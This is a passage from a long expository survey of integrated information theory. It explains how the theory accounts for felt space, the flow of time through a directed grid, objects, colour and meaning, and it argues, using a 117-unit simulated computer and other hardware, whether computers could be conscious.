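But the blue sky also supports Haun and Tononi's account, because it looks spread out even though it gives no sense of distance. Gangloff also imagines a world in which objects never change in apparent size, and concludes that it would seem flat, with two dimensions instead of three. Such a world would still be extended. Gangloff takes the breadth of the visual field as given, while Haun and Tononi set out to explain it. Movement and reach may therefore explain depth better than they explain extension.

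Depth is the largest gap in IIT's account. Haun and Tononi leave open whether visual experience has two dimensions, three or something in between. They mention that depth might be a local quality of each spot in a flat field, much as colour is, which would require an account of local qualities that the theory has not yet worked out. They also mention that depth might belong to the spatial structure itself and depend on how many distinctions have to overlap at a point. This would require a grid whose extra dimension corresponds to distance from the viewer, and not just to the thickness that groups with gaps add to any grid. Haun and Tononi also haven't worked out why visual space seems to have a centre from which the person is looking, though they suggest that links to the felt space of the body might explain it.

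## Why would a directed grid feel like passing time?

Felt time, like felt space, has stretches that contain one another, overlap and join into longer stretches, but it also has a direction. Someone who hears the fourth note of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony is still aware of the first three, which seem to be slipping away. Those three notes are still part of what the listener is hearing, so the listener doesn't have to recall them, but the four notes don't sound together like a chord.

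Having one experience after another is not enough to explain the feeling of time passing. The psychologist William James distinguished a succession of feelings from a feeling of succession. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) gives the example of two tones, C and D. If the experience of C is entirely separate from the experience of D, the two do not add up to an experience of C being followed by D.

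Renzo Comolatti, Matteo Grasso and Giulio Tononi give IIT's answer in *Why does time feel the way it does?* (*iScience*, 2025). They propose that felt time comes from a grid whose connections run mainly one way.

### Moments that point away

In integrated information theory, a *moment* is any stretch of time that a person can pick out within the present. It can be a note, a pause, two notes with a pause between them, or the whole present. Moments do not depend on sound, since time also seems to pass in silence. The recent end of the present is the "now" and the older end is the "then".

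Each moment has *directedness*, meaning that it "points away" from itself, from the now towards the then. This direction is the opposite of clock time, because a note starts in the now and recedes into the past. "Flow" in this account means only this slipping away, not how fast time seems to pass.

Moments in time, like spots in space, are related by inclusion, connection and fusion, but in time these relations have a direction. A short moment can lie at the recent end of a longer one (forward inclusion) or at its older end (backward inclusion). When two moments partly overlap, one is the predecessor and the other the successor. They share a part that is itself a moment, and together they make up a longer moment.

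In the doctoral thesis *When lightning strikes the brain*, Comolatti (2024) names two exceptions. The present as a whole includes every other moment but has nothing to connect to or fuse with. The shortest moments, or *instants*, lie inside longer ones but have no parts.

### Why CDE has a direction

The simulated grid is a line of seven units, A to G, with G at the now end and A at the then end. Each unit influences its neighbour on the then side with a weight of 0.6, itself with 0.3, and its neighbour on the now side with 0.1. Unit D, for example, takes most of its input from E and sends most of its output to C.

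Grasso and colleagues use the mechanism CDE to show what this wiring does. In an undirected grid, the cause and effect of CDE are both over C, D and E. In the directed grid, its cause is over D and E, and its effect is over C and D. The cause is shifted towards the now and the effect towards the then, which is how the theory accounts for directedness.

The rule for the units explains the shift. As long as a unit's state matches its sensory input,

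probability of keeping its present state = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is the sum of the unit's input weights. A weight counts as positive if the unit it comes from is in its present state, and negative otherwise. When all three weights are positive, x is 1 and the probability is 73 percent.

To find the effect of CDE, researchers replace B and F with noise. D takes all its input from C, D and E, so it keeps its state 73 percent of the time. C loses only the weak input from B and keeps its state 71 percent of the time. E loses its strongest input, from F, and drops to 59 percent. The integrated information of the effect is about 0.097 ibits over CD, 0.074 over CDE and 0.062 over BCD, so CD is the effect purview. The cause shifts the other way because D and E are the units with the most influence on C and D.

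### How overlaps put moments in order

Comolatti and colleagues show the directed relations with four distinctions:

| Distinction | Cause, towards the now | Effect, towards the then |
|---|---|---|
| CDE | DE | CD |
| BCDE | CDE | BCD |
| CDEF | DEF | CDE |
| BCDEF | CDEF | BCDE |

The effect of CDEF covers C, D and E, the same units as the cause of BCDE, but the effect of BCDE and the cause of CDEF share only D. This difference makes CDEF the successor and BCDE the predecessor. If each moment's cause and effect covered the same units, as they do in the grid for space, the overlap would be the same both ways and neither moment would come first.

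BCDE and CDEF overlap in the distinction CDE. Its cause and effect both lie within the cause of BCDE and within the effect of CDEF. CDE is therefore at the recent end of the earlier moment and at the older end of the later one, as the overlap between two successive moments should be.

BCDE and CDEF fuse into BCDEF. The cause of BCDEF contains all of CDEF but not all of BCDE, because it lacks B. The effect of BCDEF contains all of BCDE but not all of CDEF, because it lacks F. The longer moment, BCDEF, therefore has a recent part and an older part.

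In the row of three units discussed earlier, the relations placed b in the middle but did not distinguish one end from the other. The directed grid lacks this symmetry because reversing the row would exchange causes and effects.

The experienced order comes from the links between the grid's units, not from the order in which sounds arrive. Suppose someone swapped the strong and weak links but left the sensory input unchanged. The same units would be active at the same times, but according to the account, the listener should hear a rising scale as falling.

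Other features of felt time follow from the same relations:

| Feature of a moment | Definition |
|---|---|
| Period | all the moments it includes |
| Location | all the moments that include it |
| Duration | the number of instants it includes |
| Boundary | its shortest predecessor and shortest successor |
| Interval between two moments | the shortest moment that connects to both |

The present as a whole has no boundary under this definition, because nothing in the experience comes before or after it. According to Comolatti's thesis, it has a limit instead, much as the visual field ends without a visible edge.

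### What the simulation found

Comolatti and colleagues analysed the grid with D and G ON and the other units OFF, which represents two notes surrounded by silence. Of the 127 possible mechanisms, 79 had distinctions, the same number as in the undirected seven-unit grid. In each distinction, the cause and effect each covered at least one unit that the other did not.

There is less evidence for the other properties. Nearly a third of the 79 distinctions belong to unbroken runs of units, such as CDE, and Comolatti and colleagues limit their account to these. They demonstrate inclusion, connection and fusion on the four distinctions above and describe the same pattern between neighbouring runs throughout the grid. Unlike Haun and Tononi in their work on space, they do not count how many distinctions satisfy each property. They also include no scrambled network for comparison. The simulation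 therefore shows that a directed grid contains the pattern, but not how much of the structure fits it or which other kinds of wiring would also produce it.

Barrett and colleagues nonetheless call both this result and the account of space notable achievements, and point out that no other major theory of consciousness explains these features of experience. In their reading, the direction comes from the asymmetry between the units that influence a group and those it influences.

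Because the rule for the units refers only to whether each unit is in its present state, the pattern and strength of the distinctions are the same whichever units are ON. Silence would therefore flow just as a melody does, but a sudden note would not stand out. Comolatti and colleagues expect notes to stand out because of connections between the grid and other areas, which they did not simulate.

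They similarly explain why people feel located in the now. The now end of the grid may have denser connections to areas that drive action, and so take part in many more relations. This too is a conjecture, as is their suggestion that the grids may be in the auditory cortex and nearby areas.

### How a one-way grid can belong to a complex

A purely one-way network has a φs of zero, so it cannot be a complex. The simulated grid is not strictly one-way, because its links of 0.1 let every unit influence every other through a chain. But these links are weak, and cutting the grid near its middle, so that the then side no longer influences the now side, removes only one of them. By the published rule, the loss is less than 0.004 ibits. Unit D alone has a φs roughly 20 times higher because it influences itself. The grid by itself would therefore not be a complex, but its single units would be.

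Comolatti and colleagues instead assume that the grid is part of a larger complex. Other areas could then carry influence from the then end back to the now end, and with enough such routes, every way of cutting the complex would substantially change its causal powers. This would allow even a strictly one-way chain to belong to a complex. The 79 distinctions would form a Φ-fold for time within a larger Φ-structure.

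Nobody has simulated that larger system. The extra connections have to be strong enough to keep the grid in the complex without blurring the difference between causes and effects that gives the grid its direction.

### A structure in a single state

All the causes and effects in the example belong to the grid in a single state. In IIT, felt time is therefore a structure that exists all at once, not a process that takes as long as the experience seems to last. Grasso and colleagues define "an experience" as the shortest snapshot, which can contain a feeling of succession.

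In the model, a second row of seven units, outside the complex, works as a delay line that lets the grid hold on to recent sounds. A sound enters at the now end and moves one unit towards the then end at each step. Each unit in the delay line sets the state of the matching unit in the grid. If a step lasts about 30 milliseconds, the grid's present state holds a trace of the last 210 milliseconds.

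The delay line contains the same notes in the same order as the grid. According to IIT, this is not enough for felt time, because only an outside observer who already knows that position stands for time could read the order from it. In the grid, the order consists of overlaps among causes and effects.

As the sound moves along, each new state of the grid specifies a new structure. A note that was in the now is slightly further back in the next structure, and after seven steps it is gone. In IIT, the felt order need not match the order of events exactly. In some perceptual illusions, a later stimulus changes how people experience an earlier one. Comolatti and colleagues suggest that signals from higher areas could change units near the then end of the grid, so that the next structure contains an altered version of what just happened. Higher-level grids could also extend past the now and add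 a faint sense of the note to come.

If each state of the complex is an experience, the editing explanation also implies that the listener briefly experienced the unedited version. Supporters of the theory would have to say that people forget that experience or cannot report it, or that the editing happens before the sound reaches the grid.

### Did IIT leave time out?

Long before IIT, philosophers such as Edmund Husserl treated time as central to any description of experience. In Husserl's account, awareness of the present includes "retention" of what has just passed and "protention" of what is about to come. Critics found it strange that IIT, a theory built on describing experience, barely addressed how time is experienced.

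Kent and Wittmann (2021), in *Time consciousness*, argue that IIT and several of its rivals deal only with brief, separate moments. In 2015, Tononi and Koch wrote that each experience encompasses about 100 milliseconds, and that the seemingly continuous stream of consciousness might be a series of snapshots. Kent and Wittmann say the experienced present lasts from a few hundred milliseconds to a few seconds. Their example is "Hey Jude", which people hear as one phrase even though its two words come one after the other.

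The directed grid avoids part of this criticism because a state's content can cover more time than the state itself lasts. A 30-millisecond state could contain "Hey Jude" if the grid were long enough. The simulated grid covers only 210 milliseconds, which is less than Kent and Wittmann's range. At 30 milliseconds per unit, a present of three seconds would need a line of 100 units. The theory allows this, but nobody has found such a line in the brain.

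The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by some critics to add time to IIT's basic properties, on the grounds that experience is always extended, continuous and directed. Comolatti and colleagues reply that a basic property must be true of every conceivable experience, and that people have reported experiences without time in deep meditation and under psychedelic drugs.

Hoerl (2026), in *Time Perception*, doubts that such reports describe a complete loss of the sense of time, even when people say that time stood still. If Hoerl is right, IIT loses its best examples of timeless experience and has to rely on the claim that such experiences are conceivable. The directed grid could still explain why time seems to flow, but the theory would have to explain why every complex contains a similar structure.

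### Does a feeling of flow need something that flows?

A deeper objection is that no single state could feel like passing time, however rich its structure. On the *extensional* view, experience is itself a process. A person sees a ball roll for half a second by having an experience that lasts half a second and has parts that match the parts of the movement. Hoerl notes that this view does not need a backward-looking element like Husserl's retention. The philosopher Henri Bergson went further and held that flow is a basic feature of consciousness that nothing simpler can explain.

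The extensional view fits common sense. When a traffic light changes from red to green, people seem to see red first and green afterwards, as the light changes. IIT instead places the whole change in one state, as Husserl's account does. It also partly resembles the "cinematic" view, on which experience is a series of still frames, because each state brings a new experience. Unlike a still frame, however, each of IIT's structures contains succession.

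Comolatti and colleagues reply that the extensional view names the relation between earlier and later parts of an experience but doesn't explain what it consists of. They also find it unclear how one part of a process could physically overlap with a part that is already over. In IIT, the overlapping causes and effects all belong to the present state.

This reply works against an extensional view that treats succession as a label, but it is weaker against Bergson. He would accept that the grid has order and direction but deny that these amount to flow. A row of arrows on a page also has both, and nothing about it seems to pass. Proponents of IIT could answer that the arrows are ordered only for a reader, while the grid's order exists within the system. But that explains why the order belongs to the system, not why it feels like passing. They also cannot say that the structure merely *represents*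 flow, because IIT identifies the structure with the experience. They have to hold that directedness and the three directed relations are all there is to the feeling of flow.

Introspection cannot easily settle whether the feeling of succession comes from the structure of one state of the grid or from the passage from one state to the next. Comolatti and colleagues acknowledge that time is harder to examine than space because attention moves step by step and at a limited speed. By the time a listener notices that one note is slipping away behind another, the grid has passed through many states, so the report "I heard them in succession" could reflect either possibility.

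IIT also explains little about that passage. Relations bind distinctions within one structure, so none connects one state's structure to the next. In the model, a short note belongs to seven successive structures, first as the latest sound and then as an increasingly old one, yet the listener seems to hear it once. A defender can reply that the listener has only one of these experiences at any instant, and that each contains the note once. The stream would then feel continuous because neighbouring structures have nearly the same content. The extensional view instead explains continuity by holding that the experience itself extends through time, but it does not yet have a physical account of the felt order as specific as the grid.

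## Can the same method explain objects, colours and meanings?

For space and time, IIT researchers described an experience and then looked for wiring whose cause-effect structure had the same pattern. In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso and colleagues extend this method to objects and sketch how it might apply to colours, sounds and pains. They compare the project to chemistry, which explains a vast number of compounds by a few elements and the ways they bond. Much of the project is still a plan, and they call the part about colours and pains a proof of concept.

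### What makes a mark an S

Someone who cannot read sees the letter S as a curved mark. After learning the character, they see the curves as a single shape. Once they know that an S can also be small, slanted or handwritten, they see that shape as an S. Grasso and colleagues take these changes to be part of the experience itself. They call the particular shape a *configuration*, which needs all its features at once, and the general type a *concept*, which needs only one of many alternative configurations. An object is then a configuration bound to a concept, and *hierarchy* sets objects apart from space and time.

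The matching wiring would be a tree. Units at the bottom respond to features such as edges. Units above them turn ON only when several features occur together, and a unit at the top turns ON when any of several configurations occurs. Grasso and colleagues expect to find such trees in the ventral visual stream, a chain of visual areas where some cells respond to faces. Connections would also have to run back down the tree, because a strictly one-way network has a φs of zero.

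Tononi and Boly argue that the alternatives also have to be part of the structure. On their account, an A could not feel like a letter unless it belonged to a larger hierarchy containing other letters that the reader is not looking at. IIT allows this because silent units also have causes and effects. But introspection supports this claim less well than the account of space. People can attend to the left half of the sky and find it there, but they cannot attend to the unseen letters in the same way. A sceptic could say that the reader knows about the other letters without experiencing them.

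Tononi and Boly also point out that no system can have every concept that applies to its own states. For example, three binary units have eight states, which allow 2^8 = 256 groupings, but the units can specify at most seven distinctions.

Tononi and Boly cite the effects of brain damage as evidence for the hierarchy. Some people with agnosia can copy a drawing of an object accurately without understanding what they have drawn. Conversely, a patient with damaged early visual areas reported a vague feeling of something moving but denied seeing anything. These cases suggest that features and concepts can occur separately in experience. However, researchers would expect such cases under almost any theory in which the visual system works in stages.

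The account of objects also lacks a precise rule. In the account of space, a distinction's cause and effect cover the same units, and in the account of time they cover different ones. Neither Grasso and colleagues nor Tononi and Boly give a comparable test for hierarchy, and the full account was still in preparation in 2026. Until it appears, nobody can check whether a given tree has the right structure in the way that Haun and Tononi could check their grid.

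### Working backwards to colour

People can tell red from orange and say that red is closer to orange than to blue, but they cannot find parts within the redness of red. IIT researchers call such qualities *narrow qualia*. Other examples are pitch and the burning quality of a pain. Grasso and colleagues propose to begin with the brain and work back to the experience, because there is no description of the parts to start from.

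Tononi and Boly suggest starting with minicolumns, which are narrow columns of neurons in the visual cortex. Some minicolumns respond in opposite ways to opposing colours. Tononi and Boly conjecture that a small, tightly connected group of these minicolumns, called a *clique*, sits at every point of the grid that gives rise to felt space. Researchers would model the connections within a clique and calculate its cause-effect structure, which Tononi and Boly call a *kernel*. They would then check whether the kernels account for what people know about colours, such as which hues look alike and how hue relates to brightness.

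The proposal constrains how the neurons for different colours can be connected. A cause-effect structure contains no labels, so if the neurons for red and green were connected in mirror-image ways, swapping their states would produce the same kernel, and red would feel like green. Each hue therefore needs a kernel with its own pattern. Tononi and Boly conclude that two people with the same structure could not see colours differently, which rules out the "inverted spectrum" thought experiment, in which one person's red is another's green.

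They also suggest that introspection fails here because the brain may have no connections that can make just a few neurons inside a clique more responsive. Attention can do this for a patch of neighbouring neurons in the grid, so a person can pick out one part of the sky.

None of this is a tested account. In 2025, Tononi and Boly wrote that IIT researchers had not yet tried to explain narrow qualia, and Grasso and colleagues still present their approach to colour as speculation. Pain is even further from being explained, because Tononi and Boly think it combines many contents. Pain in a fingertip might include a burning kernel, a place in bodily space, a stretch of time, and concepts such as "myself" and "bad". They mention patients who can tell painful stimuli from others but do not find them unpleasant, which suggests that at least the unpleasantness is a separate component.

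Tononi and Boly call the reversed reasoning "inference from a good explanation". They argue that if the identity between experience and structure holds where people can check it, researchers can rely on it where people cannot. Scientists often reason this way, as when geologists use physics that is well tested at the surface to infer what the Earth's core is like. IIT has less to start from, with only simulated patterns for space and time and an unfinished account of objects.

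Reversing the direction also removes an important check. Haun and Tononi described felt space before they analysed any network, so a network could fail to match the description, and the scrambled one did. Red has no such description. Researchers could compare the similarities among kernels with the similarities among hues, but many different structures might share the same similarities. Redness may also have no parts at all. The limits of attention would explain why people can't find the parts, but they are not evidence that the parts exist.

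Experiments could restore some of the check. Tononi and Boly suggest changing the activity or the connections of selected neurons in a clique and testing whether the colour the person sees changes. Many theories allow that changing the activity would change the colour, so it would be more telling if the colour changed when the connections were altered but the activity stayed the same.

### Many contents in one experience

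If these accounts succeed, seeing a red S on a page will involve a kernel for the red, spots for its place, a configuration for its shape and a concept for the letter. In IIT, each of these contents is a Φ-fold, a part of a single Φ-structure. Relations bind the shape to its place wherever their distinctions overlap, so the contents don't need to be assembled afterwards.

The closest thing to a simulation of such a structure is the 13-unit network from *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, mentioned earlier as an example of a partial calculation. Its eight lower units, A to H, form a line like the grid for space, and each of its four detectors reads five neighbouring units. In version B1, a detector turns ON when two or three adjacent units in the middle of its five are ON and the rest are OFF. Mayner and colleagues call this pattern a segment. The detectors are meant to supply configurations,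 and the top unit, M, is meant to supply the general concept.

Mayner and colleagues first analysed the network with no input, as in a dream. This gave the sample of 115 distinctions and 54,432 relations mentioned earlier. They assumed that the network was a complex, or part of one, without testing every state. They chose the sample partly based on the unpublished account of objects, so it is not an independent test of that account.

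When detector I and unit M were ON, detector I had one of the largest Φ-folds, at 8.88 ibits, and all but 0.09 ibits of this came from relations. Many groups of units had their effect on I, and so did I itself, so its distinction overlapped with theirs. Within the theory, this is how a single detector can bring together a shape, its place and a concept.

### Why the feeling is supposed to be the meaning

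Suppose someone dreams of a friend's face. Their eyes are closed, they are doing nothing, and the friend may be far away. Tononi and Boly ask what makes the activity in the dreamer's brain mean "my friend" at that moment. They argue that the meaning must come from the neurons' present connections and states, although the dreamer's history explains how the brain came to be wired as it is. For the dreamer, the experience is all there is, so what it means is the same as how it feels, and without the feeling of familiarity the face would no longer be the friend's.

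*Shannon information and integrated information* (Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, 2024) contrasts this with the information in a message. In its example, Alice sees the house on fire and texts Bob. In Claude Shannon's theory of communication, the amount of information in a text depends only on its probability. A text with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries 10 bits, whether it is about a fire or dinner. In IIT, Alice communicates her meaning to the extent that the text triggers a Φ-fold in Bob like her own. The match is never perfect, because no two people have exactly the same wiring.

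The dream is a good argument that an experience can mean something to a person without any object in front of them, but it doesn't settle what the experience is about. If the friend has an identical twin, two dreamers could have the same experience of a face while one is thinking of the friend and the other of the twin. IIT can accept this by treating reference to the world as a separate question. But then the claim that "the meaning is the feeling" is partly a decision to use "meaning" only for what the experience is like for the subject.

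### How much of an experience a stimulus triggers

If meaning comes from within, perception also needs a different description. Mayner and colleagues hold that a stimulus only puts the complex into a certain state, and that its wiring gives that state meaning. On the usual view, the brain extracts information from the stimulus.

To measure the stimulus's share, they fixed eight sensors outside the network in a chosen pattern for five time steps. For each group of units, they then calculated a *triggering coefficient*:

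triggering coefficient = log₂(p / q) / log₂(1 / q)

Here p is the probability of the group's state after this stimulus, and q is its average probability over all 256 possible stimuli. The coefficient is 1 if the stimulus makes the state certain and 0 if it makes the state no more likely than average.

One stimulus, 01110011, contained a segment and turned on detector I and unit M. The coefficient for M was 0.83. The published values imply that M was ON about 87 percent of the time after this stimulus, compared with 44 percent on average.

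The *perceptual richness* is the part of Φ that the stimulus triggered. It is the sum of each distinction's Φ-fold multiplied by its coefficient. In the earlier example with two distinctions, Distinction 1 accounted for 0.9 ibits of Φ and Distinction 2 for 1.6. With coefficients of 1 and 0.5, the perceptual richness would be 0.9 × 1 + 1.6 × 0.5 = 1.7 ibits out of 2.5. In a dream, the coefficients would be close to zero, although Φ could be just as high.

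A group with a high coefficient can still contribute nothing to the experience. If its cause or effect is reducible, or conflicts with the state that the whole complex specifies, the group has no distinction for the coefficient to multiply. Mayner and colleagues suggest that this happens when each eye sees a different picture and the person experiences only one, although neurons still respond to the other.

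Mayner and colleagues built a second version of the network, B2, whose detectors respond when one or three units in the middle of their five are ON, but not when two are. A stimulus with three adjacent ON units produced identical activity in B1 and B2, yet their cause-effect structures differed. The detectors were in the same states but would have responded differently to other stimuli. They conclude that B1 interprets the stimulus as a segment, while B2 interprets it as an odd number of units.

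The calculation supports the claim that the structures differ, but not these particular interpretations of them. "Segment" and "odd" come from the rules that the researchers gave the detectors. To show that the meanings are intrinsic, someone would have to recover them from the two structures without knowing the rules.

### Matching a system to its surroundings

B1 can also perceive things that are not there. In one simulated environment, every source produced pairs of adjacent ON units, but two pairs sometimes overlapped and looked like a group of three. B1 responded to these overlaps, and to the same pattern produced by random noise, as it did to a real group of three. IIT therefore doesn't require an experience to represent anything in the world. Mayner and colleagues still expect evolution and learning to favour wiring that responds to important features of an animal's surroundings.

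They measure this fit, which they call *matching*, with sequences of stimuli. They combine all the distinctions and relations that a sequence triggers, counting each only once, at its highest value. The total is high when the stimuli trigger rich structures that differ from one another. Matching is the average total for sequences from an environment minus the average total for random sequences. The sequences must be fairly short, because a long enough random sequence would contain every possible stimulus and trigger everything the network can perceive.

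In 32 trials with sequences of four stimuli, B1 matched an environment full of segments better than one full of single points and groups of three. B2 showed the opposite pattern. Since Mayner and colleagues had designed each network for its own environment, the result confirms that the measure works as intended. The trials did not test whether learning would raise matching in a network that started without the right detectors.

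For real brains, researchers have to use the variety of neural activity instead. In a brain-scanning study that Tononi and Boly cite, activity in the cortex was most varied when people watched a film, less varied when the film was out of order, and least varied when they watched television static. In scalp-electrode studies, activity was also more varied for clips that people found more meaningful. Static contains more Shannon information than a film, so these results fit the view that meaning depends on what a stimulus triggers. But a theory in which the brain extracts information from stimuli could also explain them, since a film gives the brain more to recognise and remember than static.

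## What cause-effect structure would computer hardware have?

Researchers have studied all the networks described so far by simulating them on ordinary computers. According to IIT, a computer that simulates a grid does not have the grid's cause-effect structure. The theory applies to the computer's own transistors and wires, whose cause-effect structure depends on how they are connected.

### Why the program does not count

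A transition probability matrix describes what happens when an experimenter sets physical units to chosen states. In a simulated network, unit D is a number in memory. An experimenter can change that number, but the number does not act directly on simulated unit C. The processor fetches it, combines it with other numbers as the program specifies, and writes the result to the memory reserved for C. The causes and effects belong to the memory cells and logic gates, many of which process every simulated unit in turn.

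Tononi and Koch compare this to a computer that simulates a giant star but does not bend space-time around itself. They add that the physical computer is as real as a brain and has its own causal powers. They suspect that it would break into many small complexes with low Φ, because each gate connects to few others, and that these complexes would exist at the very fast timescale of the computer's clock.

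The comparison with a star assumes part of what it is meant to show, which is that experience, like gravity, would be missing from a simulation. A simulated calculator still gives real sums, and *computational functionalism*, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, treats experience as more like those sums. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes IIT as a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism, because under IIT even a flawless simulation of a human brain would not affect whether the computer running it is conscious.

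*From cacophony to hierarchy* treats this as a disagreement about which level of description matters, the computation or the physical causal structure beneath it. Its illustrative estimates of the probability that current language models are conscious range from below 0.01 to about 0.8. The estimates depend as much on which level readers favour as on how they interpret the evidence about the models.

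### A computer of 117 units

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, worked through a case small enough to calculate. Their target is a network of four binary units, P, Q, R and S. Their simulator is a basic stored-program computer of 117 units, which keeps its instructions in memory as ordinary computers do. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, describe how it works:

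1. Data registers hold the simulated state of P, Q, R and S.
2. Program and instruction registers hold the target's transition table.
3. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among its inputs, combines the simulated state with the table to find the next state.
4. Buffer units hold the result until the clock lets the data registers take it over.

One simulated step takes eight updates of the computer. Apart from this delay, the two systems run through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

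The four target units form a single complex with a high Φ for such a small system, but the computer as a whole has a φs of zero. It splits into 24 complexes, each with few distinctions, few relations and a Φ of at most 6 ibits. IIT does not add these values because it treats each complex as a separate subject. The computer also split this way in other states.

The clock alone would be enough to bring φs down to zero, since it times the registers and nothing in the registers changes it.

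Marshall and colleagues could analyse so many units because most causal influence in the computer has to pass through central components, and these bottlenecks allow shortcuts in the analysis.

The researchers then chose a new target, four units W, X, Y and Z that follow Rule 110, in which a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The new target had a very different cause-effect structure from the old one, but the structures in the computer stayed simple and much the same. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) makes the stronger claim that this computer's structures would be identical whatever it simulated. It is safer to say they would be much the same, because a new program leaves the wiring unchanged but puts some memory units into different states, and a unit's state can affect the cause and effect it specifies.

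Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could reproduce human behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons of a brain, without reproducing human experience. Marshall and colleagues argue that engineers could extend the 117-unit design to any size and that it would break up for the same reasons. They infer this from the architecture, since nobody has unfolded a larger version. The inference is convincing for the machine as a whole, because one-way influence gives a φs of zero at any size. It is less convincing for the fragments, because the low Φ of the 24 complexes in this small machine does not limit the Φ of the many loops inside a processor with billions of transistors.

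The 2026 definition of φs raises a different problem because it gives every noiseless system a φs of zero. The target must be noiseless, since the computer reproduces its sequence of states exactly, so the target as a whole would have no Φ-structure either. A little noise would probably restore the contrast, as it would for the coin counters, because the target's φs would rise above zero while one-way influence kept the computer's at zero. Marshall and colleagues propose adding controlled noise to both the target and the computer in future work.

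### Could larger units rescue the simulation?

Single gates may be the wrong units. Suppose someone groups each of the registers for P, Q, R and S with the circuits that update it, and treats eight updates as one step. The computer then seems to consist of four large units that together behave exactly like the target. If IIT accepted this grouping, the large units would have the target's transition table and therefore its Φ-structure.

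IIT does not allow gates to be grouped freely into large units, because each unit must itself meet adjusted versions of the theory's requirements, including irreducibility. Without this rule, researchers could assemble an integrated whole from parts that are not wholes themselves. According to Marshall and colleagues, the groups of gates that do qualify as units do not match what the computer is computing, and the bottlenecks rule out a complex with high Φ at coarser grains too. The design suggests one difficulty, since all four registers rely on the same program and clock, which cannot belong to four separate units at once.

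The result therefore depends on a rule about which groups of parts count as one thing. IIT derives this rule from its own principles, and no measurement of the computer could confirm it. A functionalist could agree that transition tables are the right description but reject the rule, and hold that the computer has the target's structure at the coarser grain.

### Predictions for other hardware

Nobody has unfolded the cause-effect structure of any full chip. The published calculations cover small models, and predictions for real hardware extend those results by analogy.

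| Hardware | Nearest result | Predicted structure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-program computer | 117-unit model | many small complexes, none matching the program | calculated for the model, inferred for real machines |
| Weakly coupled modules | six-unit modular network | separate complexes inside the modules | inferred |
| One-way pipeline or array | rule for feedforward networks | none for the whole, small complexes where a part feeds back on itself | general rule for the whole, inferred for the parts |
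| Lattice with physical feedback | six-unit specialised lattice | possibly one complex with a very high Φ | inferred |

Many processors consist of cores that do most of their work separately and exchange data through shared channels. The six-unit modular network split into three complexes because the links between its pairs were weak, so a set of cores should not form a single complex. The low Φ of those pairs does not imply that a core would have low Φ, because each pair had only two units and a core has millions of gates. A core's structure would depend on its internal wiring, and clocks and one-way stages would probably divide the core into smaller complexes.

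In a pipeline, each stage passes its results to the next. Some AI chips contain *systolic arrays*, rectangular grids of multiplying circuits through which numbers move in fixed directions. If later circuits never influence earlier ones, φs is zero for the whole array, however large it is. A memory cell that helps determine its own next state could still be a complex of one unit. Real pipelines often send a signal backwards to pause earlier stages when a later one is full. Such a signal could raise φs above zero, but a narrow return path would keep it low.

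Engineers could also remove feedback from a circuit without changing what it does. In *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, Hanson and Walker (2019) use the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition, which rebuilds a machine with finitely many states as a chain of simpler machines in which influence runs only one way. Under IIT, the rebuilt circuit would lose any experience that the original had as a whole.

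Neuromorphic chips imitate nervous systems, with many units working in parallel and exchanging brief signals. Some give each artificial neuron its own analogue circuit, while others use one digital circuit to compute many neurons in turn. Only the first kind has physical units that correspond to the neurons. If those units had overlapping connections in both directions, they might form a large complex like the six-unit lattice. But they might not, since a slight change to that lattice pushed two units out of the complex.

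Marshall and colleagues plan to model a neuromorphic computer that imitates a small target. They expect the computer to have hardly any cause-effect structure, a rich structure unrelated to the target's, or a rich structure that resembles it. Unlike a brain, such a computer has a transition table that researchers can derive from its design. Finding φs is harder, because the hardware lacks the bottlenecks that made the 117-unit computer manageable to analyze.

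IIT therefore does not rule out conscious machines. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as a person. *AI and Consciousness* counts IIT among the more liberal theories about machines because it implies that some current AI systems are slightly conscious and that designers could achieve any degree of consciousness. This is compatible with Findlay and colleagues' result, since the small complexes in a computer might each have a minimal experience, but none of those experiences would belong to the AI system that the computer runs. To get a high Φ, a designer would have to wire the gates into the right kind of lattice, which need not run any AI.

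### Grids that only look like grids

The cells of a memory chip are laid out in rows and columns, but they connect to shared wires, and engineers design each cell to keep its value whatever its neighbours hold. Causally, the chip is closer to the map in the simulated eye, whose seven units each influenced only themselves. A systolic array is also laid out as a grid, but a circuit in it affects the next without being affected in return. In a grid that exists only in software, the numbers influence one another only through the processor.

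An experimenter could tell these cases from a physical grid by setting one unit ON and then OFF, checking whether the probabilities of its neighbour's next states change, and then repeating the test in the other direction. Influence can also return through other units, as it does around a ring, but some physical route back has to exist.

### Aaronson's error-correcting circuits

Simple hardware could have a very high Φ, which is the basis of a well-known objection to IIT. In a May 2014 blog post, *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that the theory implies some trivial systems are vastly more conscious than people.

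Aaronson used an early version of Φ, which compares the ways of splitting a system's variables into two parts, A and B. The *effective information* from A to B is the entropy of B's next state (how uncertain it is) when A is random and B is fixed. Each split's score is the sum of the effective information in both directions, divided by the number of variables in the smaller part. The split with the lowest score is the weakest, and Φ is that split's sum before the division.

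Aaronson's system has *n* variables, each of which can take *p* values, where *p* is a large prime. At each step, a table of weights called a Vandermonde matrix turns the *n* values into *n* new ones. Every block of this matrix preserves as much information as a block of its size can. With four variables, a split into two and two gives a sum of 4 log₂ p, while a split into one and three gives 2 log₂ p. Every split has the same quotient, 2 log₂ p, so the early definition did not settle whether Φ was 2 log₂ p or 4 log₂ p.

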